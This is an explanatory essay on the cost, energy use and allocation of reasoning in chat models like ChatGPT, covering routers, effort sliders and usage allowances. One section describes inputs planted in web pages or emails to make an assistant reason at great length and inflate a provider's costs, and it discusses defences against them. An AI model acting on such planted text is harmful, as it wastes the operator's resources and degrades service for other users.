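Cache compression stores the keys and values with fewer bits. Halving their size in the earlier example would make room for 160 users with 10,000 tokens each instead of 80. Developers can also design models to need less cache. In grouped-query attention, several parts of the attention mechanism share one set of keys and values, and in sliding-window attention, the model uses only a limited stretch of the preceding text. *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (2026) measured energy every 100 tokens. In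 an older small model without either design, energy use rose by up to 10% during an answer. Grouped-query attention reduced the rise, and the two designs together nearly eliminated it.

Estimates of the possible savings vary widely. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) collects published results in which speculative decoding made models two to three times as fast, and managing the cache better or compressing it raised throughput two- to fifteenfold. These gains don't simply multiply, since two methods may remove the same bottleneck.

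OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 29, 2026) reports that the company used its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of its efficiency work on GPT-5.6. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the design of its own draft model, and the improved version made token generation over 15% more efficient. That gain is relative to the previous draft model, so it understates the total savings from speculative decoding. Sol also rewrote kernels, the low-level programs that carry out the model's arithmetic on the chip. Together with other kernel work, this cut the cost of serving the models by 20%.

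OpenAI also used Sol to choose batch sizes and cache settings for different kinds of requests, and to spread requests more evenly over its hardware. It calls the savings from the second change dramatic but gives no number, and it gives no figure for cache compression. It also doesn't say what an answer costs in dollars, so the percentages are evidence that the cost is falling but don't show how high it is.

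Prompt caching, one technique in OpenAI's account, does little to cut the cost of thinking tokens. It reuses the work done on text that a model has already read, such as the instructions at the start of every request, but the model still has to produce each new chain of thought in full. OpenAI also saves by having the model write fewer tokens. It says it trained GPT-5.6 both to succeed at tasks and to take a more direct path through them.

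### What 100 million long answers would cost

The list price is what OpenAI charges developers who use its models in their own software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, a page for developers, listed $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens in August 2026. Thinking tokens count as output, so 5,000 of them cost

5,000 × $1.20 / 1,000,000 = $0.006

A visible reply of 300 tokens adds $0.00036, which means that thinking makes up about 94% of the price of the output.

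If ChatGPT users asked for 100 million such answers a day, the thinking tokens would cost $600,000 a day, or about $219 million a year. That volume is an assumption, equal to one long answer a day for every ten of ChatGPT's billion weekly users. The cost depends just as much on the length of the chain. It would be $240,000 a day at 2,000 thinking tokens per answer, Luna's average at medium effort in Artificial Analysis' tests, and $3.4 million a day at 28,000, its average at max effort.

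None of these amounts is OpenAI's own cost. A company may set its list price above cost to make a profit, or below cost to win customers. The price also has to help pay for staff, training and chips that stand idle at night, and it can change faster than the cost of running a model. In late July, OpenAI wrote that Luna cost 80% less than Sol. In August, Luna's output price was 90% below that of the mid-sized Terra. Unless Terra costs more than Sol, OpenAI probably cut Luna's price by at least half within weeks, and its costs are unlikely to have fallen that fast.

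Chips account for more of the cost than electricity does. Yang and Armour compared four hardware platforms at equal output, using second-hand prices. The chips cost about $24,000 to $34,000, and running them continuously used $500 to $1,700 of electricity a year at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. Even if the chips last five years, they cost several times as much per year as the electricity. A provider whose chips are fully used must buy more or make users wait, so the chip capacity a long answer takes up can matter more than the energy it uses. At night, when many chips are idle, the same answer may cost little more than the electricity.

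### Electricity per answer

The best-known figure for a chatbot's electricity use, now more than a year old, comes from *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that the median text prompt in Gemini's apps used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of this, the servers' ordinary processors and memory used 0.06, and idle machines and data center overhead, such as cooling, used about 0.02 each. The total had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year. Google attributes most of that to better models, and a factor of only 1.4 to keeping its machines busier.

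OpenAI has since published a comparable measurement. In *Inference Water and Energy Use*, Chun, Donnelly and colleagues (2026) estimated that the median query in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used 0.33 watt-hours in July 2026. They traced 0.1% of queries to the servers that processed them and included the energy used by cooling and idle capacity. Their data center records covered just over a quarter of OpenAI's inference capacity, so the result depends on the rest being similar.

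The median energy per answer doesn't show how much energy extended reasoning uses. If nine out of ten answers take 0.3 watt-hours and the tenth takes 4, the median is 0.3 but the average is 0.67. The long answers could double in length without changing the median. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts, including those with high token counts, uses a disproportionate amount of energy. That makes sense for describing a typical prompt, but a provider's electricity bill depends on the average. Google also starts from each model's average energy and reports the figure for the model that served the median prompt, so the reported figure can drop sharply when everyday questions move to a smaller model.

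For reasoning answers, there are measurements of open models and estimates from computer simulations. Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft simulated models with more than 200 billion parameters on busy servers. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to cover the same parts of the system.

| Source | Ordinary answer | Reasoning answer | Ratio | What the figures cover |
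|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | 0.05 Wh | 1.3 Wh | 25 | Measured, AI chips only |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 Wh | 3.9 Wh | 13 | Simulated, whole server and data center overhead |
| Bahi | 0.34 Wh | 4.7 Wh | 14 | Median of selected estimates, whole server and data center overhead |

A rough calculation shows where a figure like 3.9 watt-hours comes from. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws about 7 kilowatts when busy. If it generates 3,000 tokens per second across all users, each token takes 2.3 joules and 5,000 tokens take 3.2 watt-hours. Adding 20% for cooling and power conversion gives 3.9 watt-hours. Faster software or newer chips would lower the result in proportion.

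Both of the higher estimates may be inaccurate. Oviedo and colleagues assumed that the server keeps its speed beyond 4,000 tokens, which they acknowledge probably underestimates the energy used for very long answers. Bahi's estimates for a reasoning answer range from 1.1 to 34 watt-hours, and nine of the ten estimates behind the 4.7 figure come from a single modelling study, so it is not an independent confirmation. Chung and colleagues measured only the AI chips. If the rest of the system adds as much as it does at Google, their 1.3 watt-hours would rise to about 2.2.

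The ratios in the table also compare different kinds of questions, because people's everyday chats differ from the problems used to test reasoning. Switching thinking on for the same question makes a smaller difference. Yang and Armour tested 44 pairs in which the same model answered the same benchmark questions with thinking on and off. Thinking multiplied the energy by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points. Eight of the 44 scored lower with thinking on, partly because the limit on output length cut off 17% of answers, compared with 3% with thinking off. Models write long solutions to hard benchmark questions even with thinking off, which keeps the energy ratio down. The ratio may be much larger for simple questions.

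Which model is used can affect energy use more than whether thinking is on. Among the models that solved over 80% of the AIME problems, the chips used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer, depending on the model and hardware. In one comparison, a 30-billion-parameter IBM model with thinking on used 27 times as much energy as a Google model with thinking off, and scored slightly lower. Token counts don't reliably show which model uses more energy, because in about a fifth of model pairs, the one that wrote fewer tokens used more.

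### Electricity for a billion people

By Bahi's rule, a billion people who each use E watt-hours a day draw an average of E/24 gigawatts. Twenty short answers and three reasoning answers a day take 21 watt-hours per person, about two thirds of it for the reasoning answers. For a billion people, that is 0.88 gigawatts, or 7.7 terawatt-hours a year, which is 1.4% of the 565 terawatt-hours that the research firm Gartner expects all data centers to use in 2026. Because Bahi's range for reasoning answers is wide, daily use per person could be anywhere from 6.6 to 122 watt-hours.

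The assumed 100 million long answers a day would take much less. At 3.9 watt-hours each, they would use 0.39 gigawatt-hours a day, or an average of 16 megawatts. Across Bahi's range, the average would be from about 5 to 140 megawatts. Even the high figure is modest next to the largest AI data centers, but it assumes an average of only one long answer per weekly user every ten days.

Oviedo and colleagues estimate by simulation that a billion ordinary queries a day use about 0.7 gigawatt-hours, and that the total rises to 1.7 if one in ten is a long reasoning query. They expect near-term efficiency gains to bring it back to 0.8, but warn that cheaper answers may lead people to ask for more and longer ones. Total energy use then depends on whether efficiency or use grows faster, which the simulation can't show because it fixes the number of queries.

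Agents, which carry out long tasks through many model calls, may add more to electricity use than thinking in chat. Bahi estimates that one coding-agent task uses 150 watt-hours, as much as 32 reasoning answers. The figure is rough because it combines one person's usage logs with estimates of the energy per token.

### Will the burden last?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that reasoning models have made AI progress more expensive, because developers pay for thinking tokens every time a model is used, whereas they pay for training only once. On one set of hard mathematics problems, reinforcement learning raised the score by only six points when the number of tokens stayed the same. It also taught the model to use chains of reasoning up to thirty times as long, which added another 28 points. Most of the gain therefore required answers that cost up to thirty times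 as much.

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He bases this mainly on two charts that OpenAI published for o1. With 100 times more inference, its score on AIME rose from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. With 100 times more training, it rose from about 33% to 66%, or roughly half as many points per tenfold increase. At that rate, a 60-point gain takes four tenfold increases in training, or 10,000 times more, instead of two. Ord concludes that developers will soon be unable to afford further increases in reinforcement learning, and that most of the remaining gains will have to come from longer chains of thought.

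*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argues that new abilities often have high costs per use at first, but that those costs probably don't stay high. Its example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high effort to solve roughly 27% of it. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million. Token use fell by a factor of nearly nine, but the cost fell only by a factor of three because GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token.

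A threefold drop in cost over eight months is about a fivefold drop over a year, which fits the lower end of Epoch AI's very rough estimate that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Costs fall because smaller models come to match larger ones, models reason more briefly, and chips and software improve. If costs kept falling by a factor of 10 each year, a $50,000 task would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

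Epoch AI also lists reasons why the decline could slow or be smaller than it looks. Models below a certain size probably can't have strong general abilities. Small models trained on the output of large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, so benchmark scores can understate the gap between the two. Eight months of data from one benchmark is also weak evidence for a yearly trend.

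Epoch AI objects to Ord's estimated factor of 10,000 because the o1 charts have few data points and no numbers on the computing axis. With added computing, a later training method improved more than twice as fast as an earlier one, though at a much smaller scale. If reinforcement learning has become that much more efficient, Ord's estimate is too high. Epoch AI still agrees with Ord that spending more on inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already sometimes solve.

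The two positions are compatible, because Ord is mostly concerned with the newest capabilities and Epoch AI with older ones as they get cheaper. Epoch AI's point is more relevant to a free chatbot. If the trend holds, a company satisfied with today's quality could offer the same answers next year for a fifth of the cost or less, which would cut the assumed $600,000 a day to $120,000 or less. But if the company uses the savings to let its free model think five times as long, the bill stays at $600,000. The cost therefore stays high only as long as companies choose to compete on the quality of long answers.

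### Cost compared with human work

Rising costs are less of a problem if the model does more valuable work. METR, an independent organization that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published by Ord in December 2025, used a METR chart to estimate what models cost per hour of human work replaced. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, as much as a human software engineer. The older o3 cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called the evidence moderate and noted that the prices METR used for OpenAI's models might be too high.

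A later reanalysis of METR's data, posted on the forum LessWrong, reached the opposite conclusion. It priced the tokens in individual runs instead of reading costs off the chart. In successful runs on tasks near a model's time horizon, current models cost about 3% as much as a human, and this share had not risen as the models improved. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months.

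The two analyses differ mainly in which cost they divide by the time horizon. Ord used the budget per task that a model needs to reach a given horizon. That budget has to cover the most expensive tasks that count toward the horizon, some of which take a human much longer than the horizon itself. GPT-5, for example, succeeded on tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but needed a budget of more than $10 per task for its horizon to reach that range. Dividing the larger amount by the horizon makes the model look several times as expensive as it was on a typical task of that length.

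The low figure leaves out failed runs, which customers also pay for, and models may succeed mostly on cheap tasks. Adding the failed runs raised the median cost noticeably for o1 and o3 but revealed no upward trend across models. The reanalysis also had to estimate costs from total token counts, without knowing the split between input and output. It is still the better evidence on cost per hour of work because it uses what each run consumed rather than the most it was allowed to consume.

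Neither analysis shows whether a company can afford to give long answers away. A 5,000-token answer costs $0.006, which pays for about a fifth of a second of an engineer's time at $120 an hour, so an answer that saves anyone a minute is worth far more than it costs. But free users don't pay the provider for the time they save, so it has to cover the cost from subscriptions, advertising or investors' money.

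### Inputs that inflate reasoning

Some inputs make a model think much longer than the user's question requires. This often happens by accident, as when a long document contains distractors or a user gives instructions that can't all be satisfied. OpenAI reports that instructions, tools and past conversation pile up in the text its agents read, which raises costs, distracts the model and leads to unnecessary reasoning. Someone can also write such an input on purpose to raise a provider's costs or slow down its service.

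This could be attractive because the output can cost far more than the message that prompts it. At Luna's list price, reading a 100-token message costs $0.00002, while the longest output the model allows, 128,000 tokens, costs about $0.15, or more than 7,000 times as much. Developers pay for messages they send through the paid service, but the provider pays when the chatbot is free. If a company's assistant reads web pages or emails, a stranger can place the text there, and the company pays for the extra thinking. Other users can suffer too, because a chain of 128,000 tokens fills as much cache as 128 conversations of 1,000 tokens.

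The simplest defence is a limit on thinking tokens, which caps the damage from a long chain, whatever caused it. The limit also cuts off honest users with hard questions. In Yang and Armour's tests, the four Qwen configurations that lost the most from thinking had 25% to 62% of their answers cut off. In another test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash came last of four models on AIME with a limit of 32,000 tokens and first with the highest limit. A provider can reduce this harm by setting a low limit for everyday chat and a higher one when the user asks for more thought, or by having the model give its best answer so far when it reaches the limit.

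Limits on each account address repeated abuse. Developers on OpenAI's lowest paid tier can send Luna up to 500 requests and 500,000 tokens per minute, which keeps the cost of output to at most $0.60 a minute. Limits work less well against someone who opens many free accounts, so a provider also has to look for unusual patterns, such as short messages that regularly lead to very long reasoning chains.

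Keeping unnecessary text out of the model's input also helps. OpenAI's agents load tools only when they need them, and by default a tool can return no more than 10,000 tokens. But the model can request a different limit, so the default limit protects better against accidents than against text written to mislead the model. Training a model to recognize when a question is simple, contradictory or unanswerable would reduce the cost without cutting anyone off, but it is harder than setting a limit.

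## How chat products decide who gets how much thinking

A chatbot should think longer about a question when the expected improvement in the answer justifies the extra computing and waiting. Nobody knows all of these amounts in advance. Users know how much an answer matters to them, but not whether more thinking will improve it. The company knows what computing costs and can learn from past messages which kinds of questions are hard, but it can't see how much the answer matters to the user. Chat products handle this problem with buttons, routers, models that choose their own thinking time, and usage allowances.

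### When longer thinking is worth the cost

Let Δp be the increase in the chance of a right answer, V the difference in value to the user between a right answer and a wrong one, C the cost of the extra computing and W the cost of the extra waiting. Longer thinking is worthwhile when

Δp × V > C + W

At GPT-5.6 Luna's list price, 5,000 extra thinking tokens cost $0.006. At the speeds Artificial Analysis measured, Luna takes 30 to 45 seconds to write them. For someone who values their time at $20 an hour, 30 seconds are worth about $0.17, nearly thirty times the price of the tokens. If the extra thinking raises the chance of a right answer by ten percentage points, it is worthwhile for that person when a right answer is worth at least $1.73 more than a wrong one. For someone who does something else in the meantime, the lost time is worth close to nothing, so a difference of about six cents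 is enough.

V includes any harm from a wrong answer, which is almost none for a film's release date but can be great for a dose of medicine. If V is $1,000, even a tenth of a percentage point of extra accuracy is worth $1, several times the value of the time spent waiting.

The rule applies separately to each extension of the thinking. If the next 5,000 tokens add only two points, V has to be at least $8.60 to justify them. Because returns diminish, more thinking usually stops being worthwhile for a given user at some length, which is longer for questions that matter more.

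Users and companies would apply the rule differently even if they agreed on every number. Free users get the better answer and wait for it, but they don't pay for the computing, so they have no reason to save tokens. The company pays for the computing and receives only part of the benefit, through subscriptions, advertising or returning users, so it has a reason to give free users less thinking than they would get under the rule.

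### Buttons and sliders

A button or slider lets the user decide. The user knows V and W but has to guess Δp, and the names of the settings are little help. OpenAI describes Medium on ChatGPT's slider as standard thinking and High as extended thinking, without giving a number of tokens or seconds for either.

The amount of thinking at each setting also changes over time. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time at the Light and Standard settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The same update shortened Extended by mistake. OpenAI made another small cut to Standard on February 3 and restored Extended the next day, after 25 days in which people who chose it got less thinking than OpenAI intended. Users could hardly have proved this shortfall from a few answers, because the length of a model's reasoning varies from question to question. OpenAI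 also says that thinking times are not comparable between models because it tunes each one separately.

A company can also influence the choice by setting the default. When GPT-6.1 Terra reached ChatGPT Work, the part of the product that carries out longer tasks, OpenAI warned that some subscribers might see Terra at Medium among their default presets instead of the larger GPT-6.1 Sol at Light. Which combination is better depends on the task, but affected subscribers who never open the model menu get the new one.

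For free users, the Think button introduced in August 2026 is also a way to sell them a paid plan. A picture in OpenAI's announcement shows the button with a dialog titled "Get smarter answers", which offers both deeper reasoning and an upgrade to Plus. This is a sensible place to advertise, because people who ask for more thought are probably among the most likely to pay for it. However, the dialog adds a step for people who only want a better answer.

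### What a router gets right and wrong

A router makes the choice for the user. In the simplest design, a small model reads the message and estimates the probability s that longer thinking would help. If thinking raises the chance of a right answer by g on the questions where it helps, the rule becomes

s > (C + W) / (g × V)

The router can estimate s from the wording, but V usually isn't in the message. "How many milligrams can I take?" may come from a student checking homework or from someone about to take the medicine. In practice, a company sets one threshold for many users, which gives some too much thinking and others too little.

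Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 messages would benefit from long thinking. A router correctly sends 80 of these to long thinking, but also sends 90 of the other 900. In total, 170 messages, or 17%, get long thinking, and the router keeps 80% of the benefit if all 100 would have gained equally. Choosing 17% of messages at random would keep only 17% of the benefit. However, fewer than half of the 170 messages benefit from the long thinking, and 20 that would have benefited get a quick answer, without their senders knowing that the router made a mistake.

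| Router | Messages that would benefit | Of these, caught | Others sent by mistake | Messages given long thinking | Long answers that help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 80% | 10% | 17% | 47% |
| Lower threshold | 10% | 95% | 30% | 36.5% | 26% |
| Original router, fewer hard questions | 2% | 80% | 10% | 11.4% | 14% |

Lowering the threshold catches 15 more of the 100 hard questions but adds 195 long answers, or 13 for each hard question caught. At the prices above, 13 long answers cost about 8 cents in computing and more than $2 in waiting. The last row shows why a router works less well for everyday chat than for a test full of hard problems. When few questions need long thinking, most of it goes to questions that don't need it, even though the router is no worse.

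Research on routers has found large savings, but their size depends heavily on the questions. *RouteLLM* (2024), by Isaac Ong and colleagues, used comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers to train routers to choose between GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, a much cheaper open model. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, the best router reached 95% of GPT-4's score while sending it about 14% of the questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it had to send GPT-4 more than half of the questions to reach 95%. Mixtral alone reached almost 90% of GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, so the router made up only about half of the difference there.

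A cascade is a router that decides after seeing a first answer. A cheap model replies, a second program estimates whether the reply is good enough, and only doubtful cases go to an expensive model. *FrugalGPT* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) matched GPT-4's accuracy at up to 98% lower cost, with smaller savings on some tasks. A cascade can use the first answer as well as the question to make its decision, but it makes users with hard questions wait for two answers, and it misses errors that look convincing. The study is old and concerns the choice between models, but the same trade-off applies to a router that chooses between thinking levels.

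### GPT-5's router, August to December 2025

The largest public trial of a router began when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's system card, the router based its decisions on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it on signals including when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct.

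Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that GPT-5's switching software, or router, was down for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Within a week, OpenAI gave paying users a menu with Auto, Fast and Thinking modes so they could overrule the router.

Still, many more people used reasoning models than before. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted Altman's figures on August 10. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%. Willison took this as a sign that few people had used the old menu to switch from the default model, GPT-4o. By then, free users had been able to choose reasoning for about six months, so most of them evidently didn't know about it or didn't want it.

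The figures are shares of users, and the share of messages that used reasoning could be much lower. If every free user sent five messages a day and reasoning was used on a random selection of them, 7% of users would correspond to only 1.4% of messages. If the same 7% of people used reasoning for everything, the share would be 7% of messages. The figures also come from the first days after a heavily publicized launch, when people were trying out the new model. They don't separate answers the router sent to a reasoning model from those where the user asked for it. They are good evidence that automatic selection brings reasoning to people who wouldn't choose it from a menu, but they don't show how often the extra reasoning improved the answer.

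Users had complained about GPT-5 from the start. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, frequent users found the chatbot "lobotomized" and missed its old personality. Some of this anger was about the router, but some was about the new model's tone, which would have annoyed users even without routing. The complaints are therefore weak evidence of how often the router made the wrong choice.

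On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for Free and Go users. They would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could still select Thinking from a menu. OpenAI gave its reason as "to maximize choice". Gizmodo called the change a cost-saving measure and thought OpenAI was counting on many people never looking at which model they were using. Cost seems the more convincing explanation, because the change took away the automatic route to Thinking and left the manual one where it was. Speed may have mattered too, since OpenAI shortened thinking times a month later on the grounds that users preferred faster answers. If free users went back to selecting reasoning as rarely as before August, the removal cut the number who used it by more than 85%, but OpenAI gave no figure. (Gizmodo also worried about people in distress, whose messages OpenAI had been routing to its reasoning model.)

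The Think button and the August 2026 slider also leave the choice to the user. The slider uses the same model for quick answers and deeper reasoning, so moving it no longer switches to a model with a different manner. Automatic thinking remains in ChatGPT Business, where the Higher intelligence setting controls whether ChatGPT may think longer when the user has selected Instant. Unlike free users, business customers pay for a reasoning allowance, and OpenAI warns them that automatic reasoning can use it up even with Instant selected.

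There seem to be no comparable public figures for how many people press Think or move the slider. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* covers ChatGPT messages up to September 2026 and sorts them by topic, purpose, region and age, but not by thinking level. The low figures from before GPT-5 may no longer apply, because a visible button is easier to find than a menu entry and far more people now know what a reasoning model is. But those figures still give reason to doubt that most free users will use Think regularly.

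### Models that set their own thinking time

A model can also decide how long to think, either before it starts or as it goes along. Deciding as it goes lets it use information that a router lacks, because the router chooses before the thinking begins. For example, a question about a train timetable may look simple until the model notices that the journey crosses a time zone.

Developers can train this behavior by charging the model for length. Suppose the training software gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and subtracts λ for each thinking token. The model then gains from n more tokens only if

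Δp > λ × n

Here the decision rule uses a λ fixed in advance, which is the cost of a token relative to the value of a right answer. If λ = 0.00002, another 5,000 tokens are worth using only if they raise the chance of a right answer by at least ten percentage points. With a single λ, a right answer counts the same for a pub quiz as for a tax return. An effort setting helps because it lets the user indicate when an answer matters more than usual.

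*AdaptThink* (2025), by Jiajie Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University, trained a small reasoning model with a bonus for answering without thinking. The training was designed to keep overall accuracy from falling. With a bonus of 0.05, for example, thinking leads to a higher reward only if it raises accuracy by more than five percentage points. Across three sets of mathematics problems, the trained model's responses were 53% shorter on average, and its accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points. It skipped thinking much more often on school problems than on competition problems.

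The savings were that large partly because the original model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, wrote long chains of thought even for simple sums. A product that already adjusts the amount of thinking would save less. The training also needs answers that a program can check, which most everyday questions don't have.

Current models already adjust how much they think to the size of a problem, but the tests by Sun and colleagues and by Guan and colleagues showed that they often keep thinking after it stops helping.

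### Usage allowances

Subscribers who control thinking with a button or slider don't pay per answer, so they could leave the slider at its highest level all day. Companies prevent this with usage allowances. A subscriber with 20 long answers a week can use them freely if they expect only 12 questions worth thinking about. If they expect 40, they should save the long answers for the 20 that matter most. The allowance then limits use as a price would, and it leaves the choice to someone who knows the value of each answer.

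Allowances often cover two periods. A weekly limit caps total use, while a five-hour limit keeps a user from using up the week's allowance in one afternoon. OpenAI dropped the five-hour limit for ChatGPT Work and Codex after releasing GPT-5.6, then brought it back on August 25, 2026 for Plus subscribers but not for Pro. According to *Bad news* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI said the limit would help it manage its computing resources and keep the weekly allowance generous. This is plausible because a company needs fewer chips if people spread the same use more evenly over the week.

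An allowance helps people choose well only if they know how much is left and how much the next answer will use. OpenAI often makes both hard to find out. In *How are High Thinking limits calculated on ChatGPT Plus?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber who uses High for long legal and psychological analyses asked whether the limit counts messages or computing, whether users can see how much is left, and whether the limit resets after hours, days or a week. OpenAI's help page says only that thinking limits depend on the plan. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* adds that limits may vary with system conditions, especially when demand is high. Varying the limit with demand lets OpenAI use its chips more fully, but it prevents subscribers from planning a week's work around the limit.

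If an allowance counts computing, questions can use vastly different amounts of it. Based on Luna's average lengths in Artificial Analysis' tests, a million thinking tokens would cover about 1,800 tasks at low effort but only 36 at max. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* lists the main reasons one task uses more than another: the choice of model, longer inputs and outputs, higher reasoning settings, a faster mode and tasks with several steps. Users can see most of these before starting, but not how long the model will reason or how many steps it will take.

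### One allowance for chat and work

Until late 2026, long thinking in ordinary ChatGPT conversations did not reduce a subscriber's allowance for Work and Codex. OpenAI then decided to merge the allowances. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner* reported that OpenAI had begun testing the change with some Pro subscribers and would extend it to Plus, Pro and Business in December. On November 3, TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*, an opinion piece, described OpenAI's updated documentation, under which more complicated tasks would use more of the shared allowance and ordinary Instant conversations would use none. OpenAI said most subscribers shouldn't have to wait for a reset more often than before, but it didn't say how large the new allowance would be.

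The merger gives subscribers a new reason to avoid extended reasoning. A programmer who asks ChatGPT to think hard about a holiday itinerary now has less of the allowance left for code, while the same question in Instant uses none of it. Someone who rarely uses Work or Codex may be better off, because they can now put the allowance they once left untouched toward long answers in chat. Neither can calculate whether they gained without knowing the sizes of the old and new allowances.

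The shared allowance was in place by December 1, when TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reported complaints from Plus subscribers. One wrote on Reddit that they had used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes, a rate that would exhaust it in 28 minutes. Users asked OpenAI to explain how it calculates usage.

Another possible cause is a change in how OpenAI counts use of GPT-6.2. Thibault Sottiaux, who runs Codex and ChatGPT at OpenAI, had called the previous calculation a "billing mistake", and under the new one users could reach their limit up to 40% faster. That would shorten five hours of steady use to a little over three and a half, not to 28 minutes. A demanding task at a high thinking level could account for the rest, but the Reddit user's figure doesn't show what the task was, and a subscriber can work out little from a percentage on a gauge. The figure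 is also one person's experience, chosen because it was striking, so it can't show whether OpenAI's promise to most subscribers was wrong.

### What happens when the allowance runs out

When users reach a limit, the product can stop, tell them that it is switching to something weaker, or switch without telling them. Stopping is the most annoying in the moment. A silent switch can do more harm, because users go on trusting answers from a model they didn't choose. Suppose a model gets 90% of someone's questions right at High and 75% after the switch. From experience, the person expects about one answer in ten to be wrong, but now one in four is wrong.

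OpenAI's help page says that ChatGPT "may continue with another available model" after a user reaches a thinking limit, and that it shows the next reset time when available. The page doesn't say whether users are always notified of the switch. Some fallback models are also hard to identify. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant Mini for users who had reached their GPT-5.5 limit, and left it out of the model menu because users weren't meant to select it.

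| Plan and use | Allowance | After the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go, everyday text chats | Unlimited, with safeguards against abuse | Possible temporary restriction after suspected misuse |
| Plus, Medium and High | No published number | Another available model may take over |
| Pro at $100, GPT-6 Pro | Weekly, shared with GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | Another model, or wait |
| Pro at $200, GPT-6 Pro | Weekly | Automatic switch to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium |
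| Selected Plus and Pro accounts, Work and Codex | Regular allowance plus a reserve | GPT-5.6 Luna until the reserve runs out |

The table shows OpenAI's rules as of autumn 2026, and the merger may since have changed those for paying users. The promise in the first row covers only everyday chats. OpenAI lists it under the limits for Instant and gives no number for Think, so free users can't assume that long thinking is also unlimited.

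The last row describes a fallback that users are clearly told about. According to OpenAI's *Luna Reserve in Codex and ChatGPT Work*, selected subscribers see a notice or a moon symbol when they reach their regular limit, and can then continue with Luna. The reserve has its own limit. OpenAI's support staff can't add the reserve to accounts that never had it, so one subscriber may have it while another on the same plan doesn't.

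Switching to a smaller model can interrupt work even when the switch is announced. In *New “Luna Reserve” in Codex after hitting the 5-hour limit*, a forum user describes a task that failed after the switch because the model had to inspect a browser tab. OpenAI's support staff said that Luna probably lacked this ability, while the larger Sol and Terra had it. A model without the necessary tool can't finish a task however long it thinks. The same user also couldn't start a new task in Work on the web with about 90% of the reserve left, but could still start one in Codex on the desktop. This is a single report about a new feature, and the second problem may have been a bug.

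Others mainly object to losing what they pay for. In *My experience with ChatGPT free & Plus*, a Plus subscriber accepts that large models cost money and doesn't expect unlimited use, but says ChatGPT feels much closer to the free version once the allowance runs out. On a busy day, such a subscriber may get most answers from a weaker model than the one the plan advertises.

### Who gets the most thinking

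Plans differ in how much thinking they include overall and how much a single answer can get. The $20 Plus plan goes up to the High level, and individual subscribers who want a higher level have to pay $100, $200 or $500 a month for Pro. OpenAI brought back the five-hour limit for Plus in August but did not apply it to Pro. On October 29, it also doubled the Work and Codex allowances of the $100 and $500 plans.

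OpenAI's *Paid weekly Work and Codex rate limit resets* explains that Plus and Pro subscribers can also pay to reset both their five-hour and weekly limits immediately. The purchase brings the next weekly allowance forward rather than adding an extra one. Someone who buys a reset with 40% of the week's allowance left therefore gains only the 60% already used, and someone who buys it a day before the automatic reset mostly just gets the next allowance a day early.

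The case for charging for more thinking is that people will pay more when a better answer is worth more to them, and that their money helps fund free answers for everyone else. But what people pay also depends on what they can afford. A consultant may spend $200 a month to polish slides, while someone who can't afford a subscription asks the free version whether two medicines are safe together. By the decision rule, the second question deserves more thinking. A router could in principle detect such questions and give them more thinking on any plan, but since December 2025, free users of ChatGPT have had to know to ask for it.

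## Whether longer thinking makes factual answers more reliable

On factual questions, a little reasoning is usually better than none. Without a web search, reasoning for longer mostly changes how willing a model is to answer, and it often adds about as many wrong answers as right ones. For example, if someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, extended reasoning makes the answer more reliable only if the model has learned about the interaction or looks it up.

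### What reasoning can and can't supply

Suppose a user asks how old a novelist was when her first book came out. If a model learned her birth year and the book's publication year in training, writing out the subtraction helps it avoid an arithmetic mistake. Longer reasoning also gives it a chance to notice that two dates it remembers conflict, or to search the web before it answers. But a model that never learned her birth year can only guess unless it searches.

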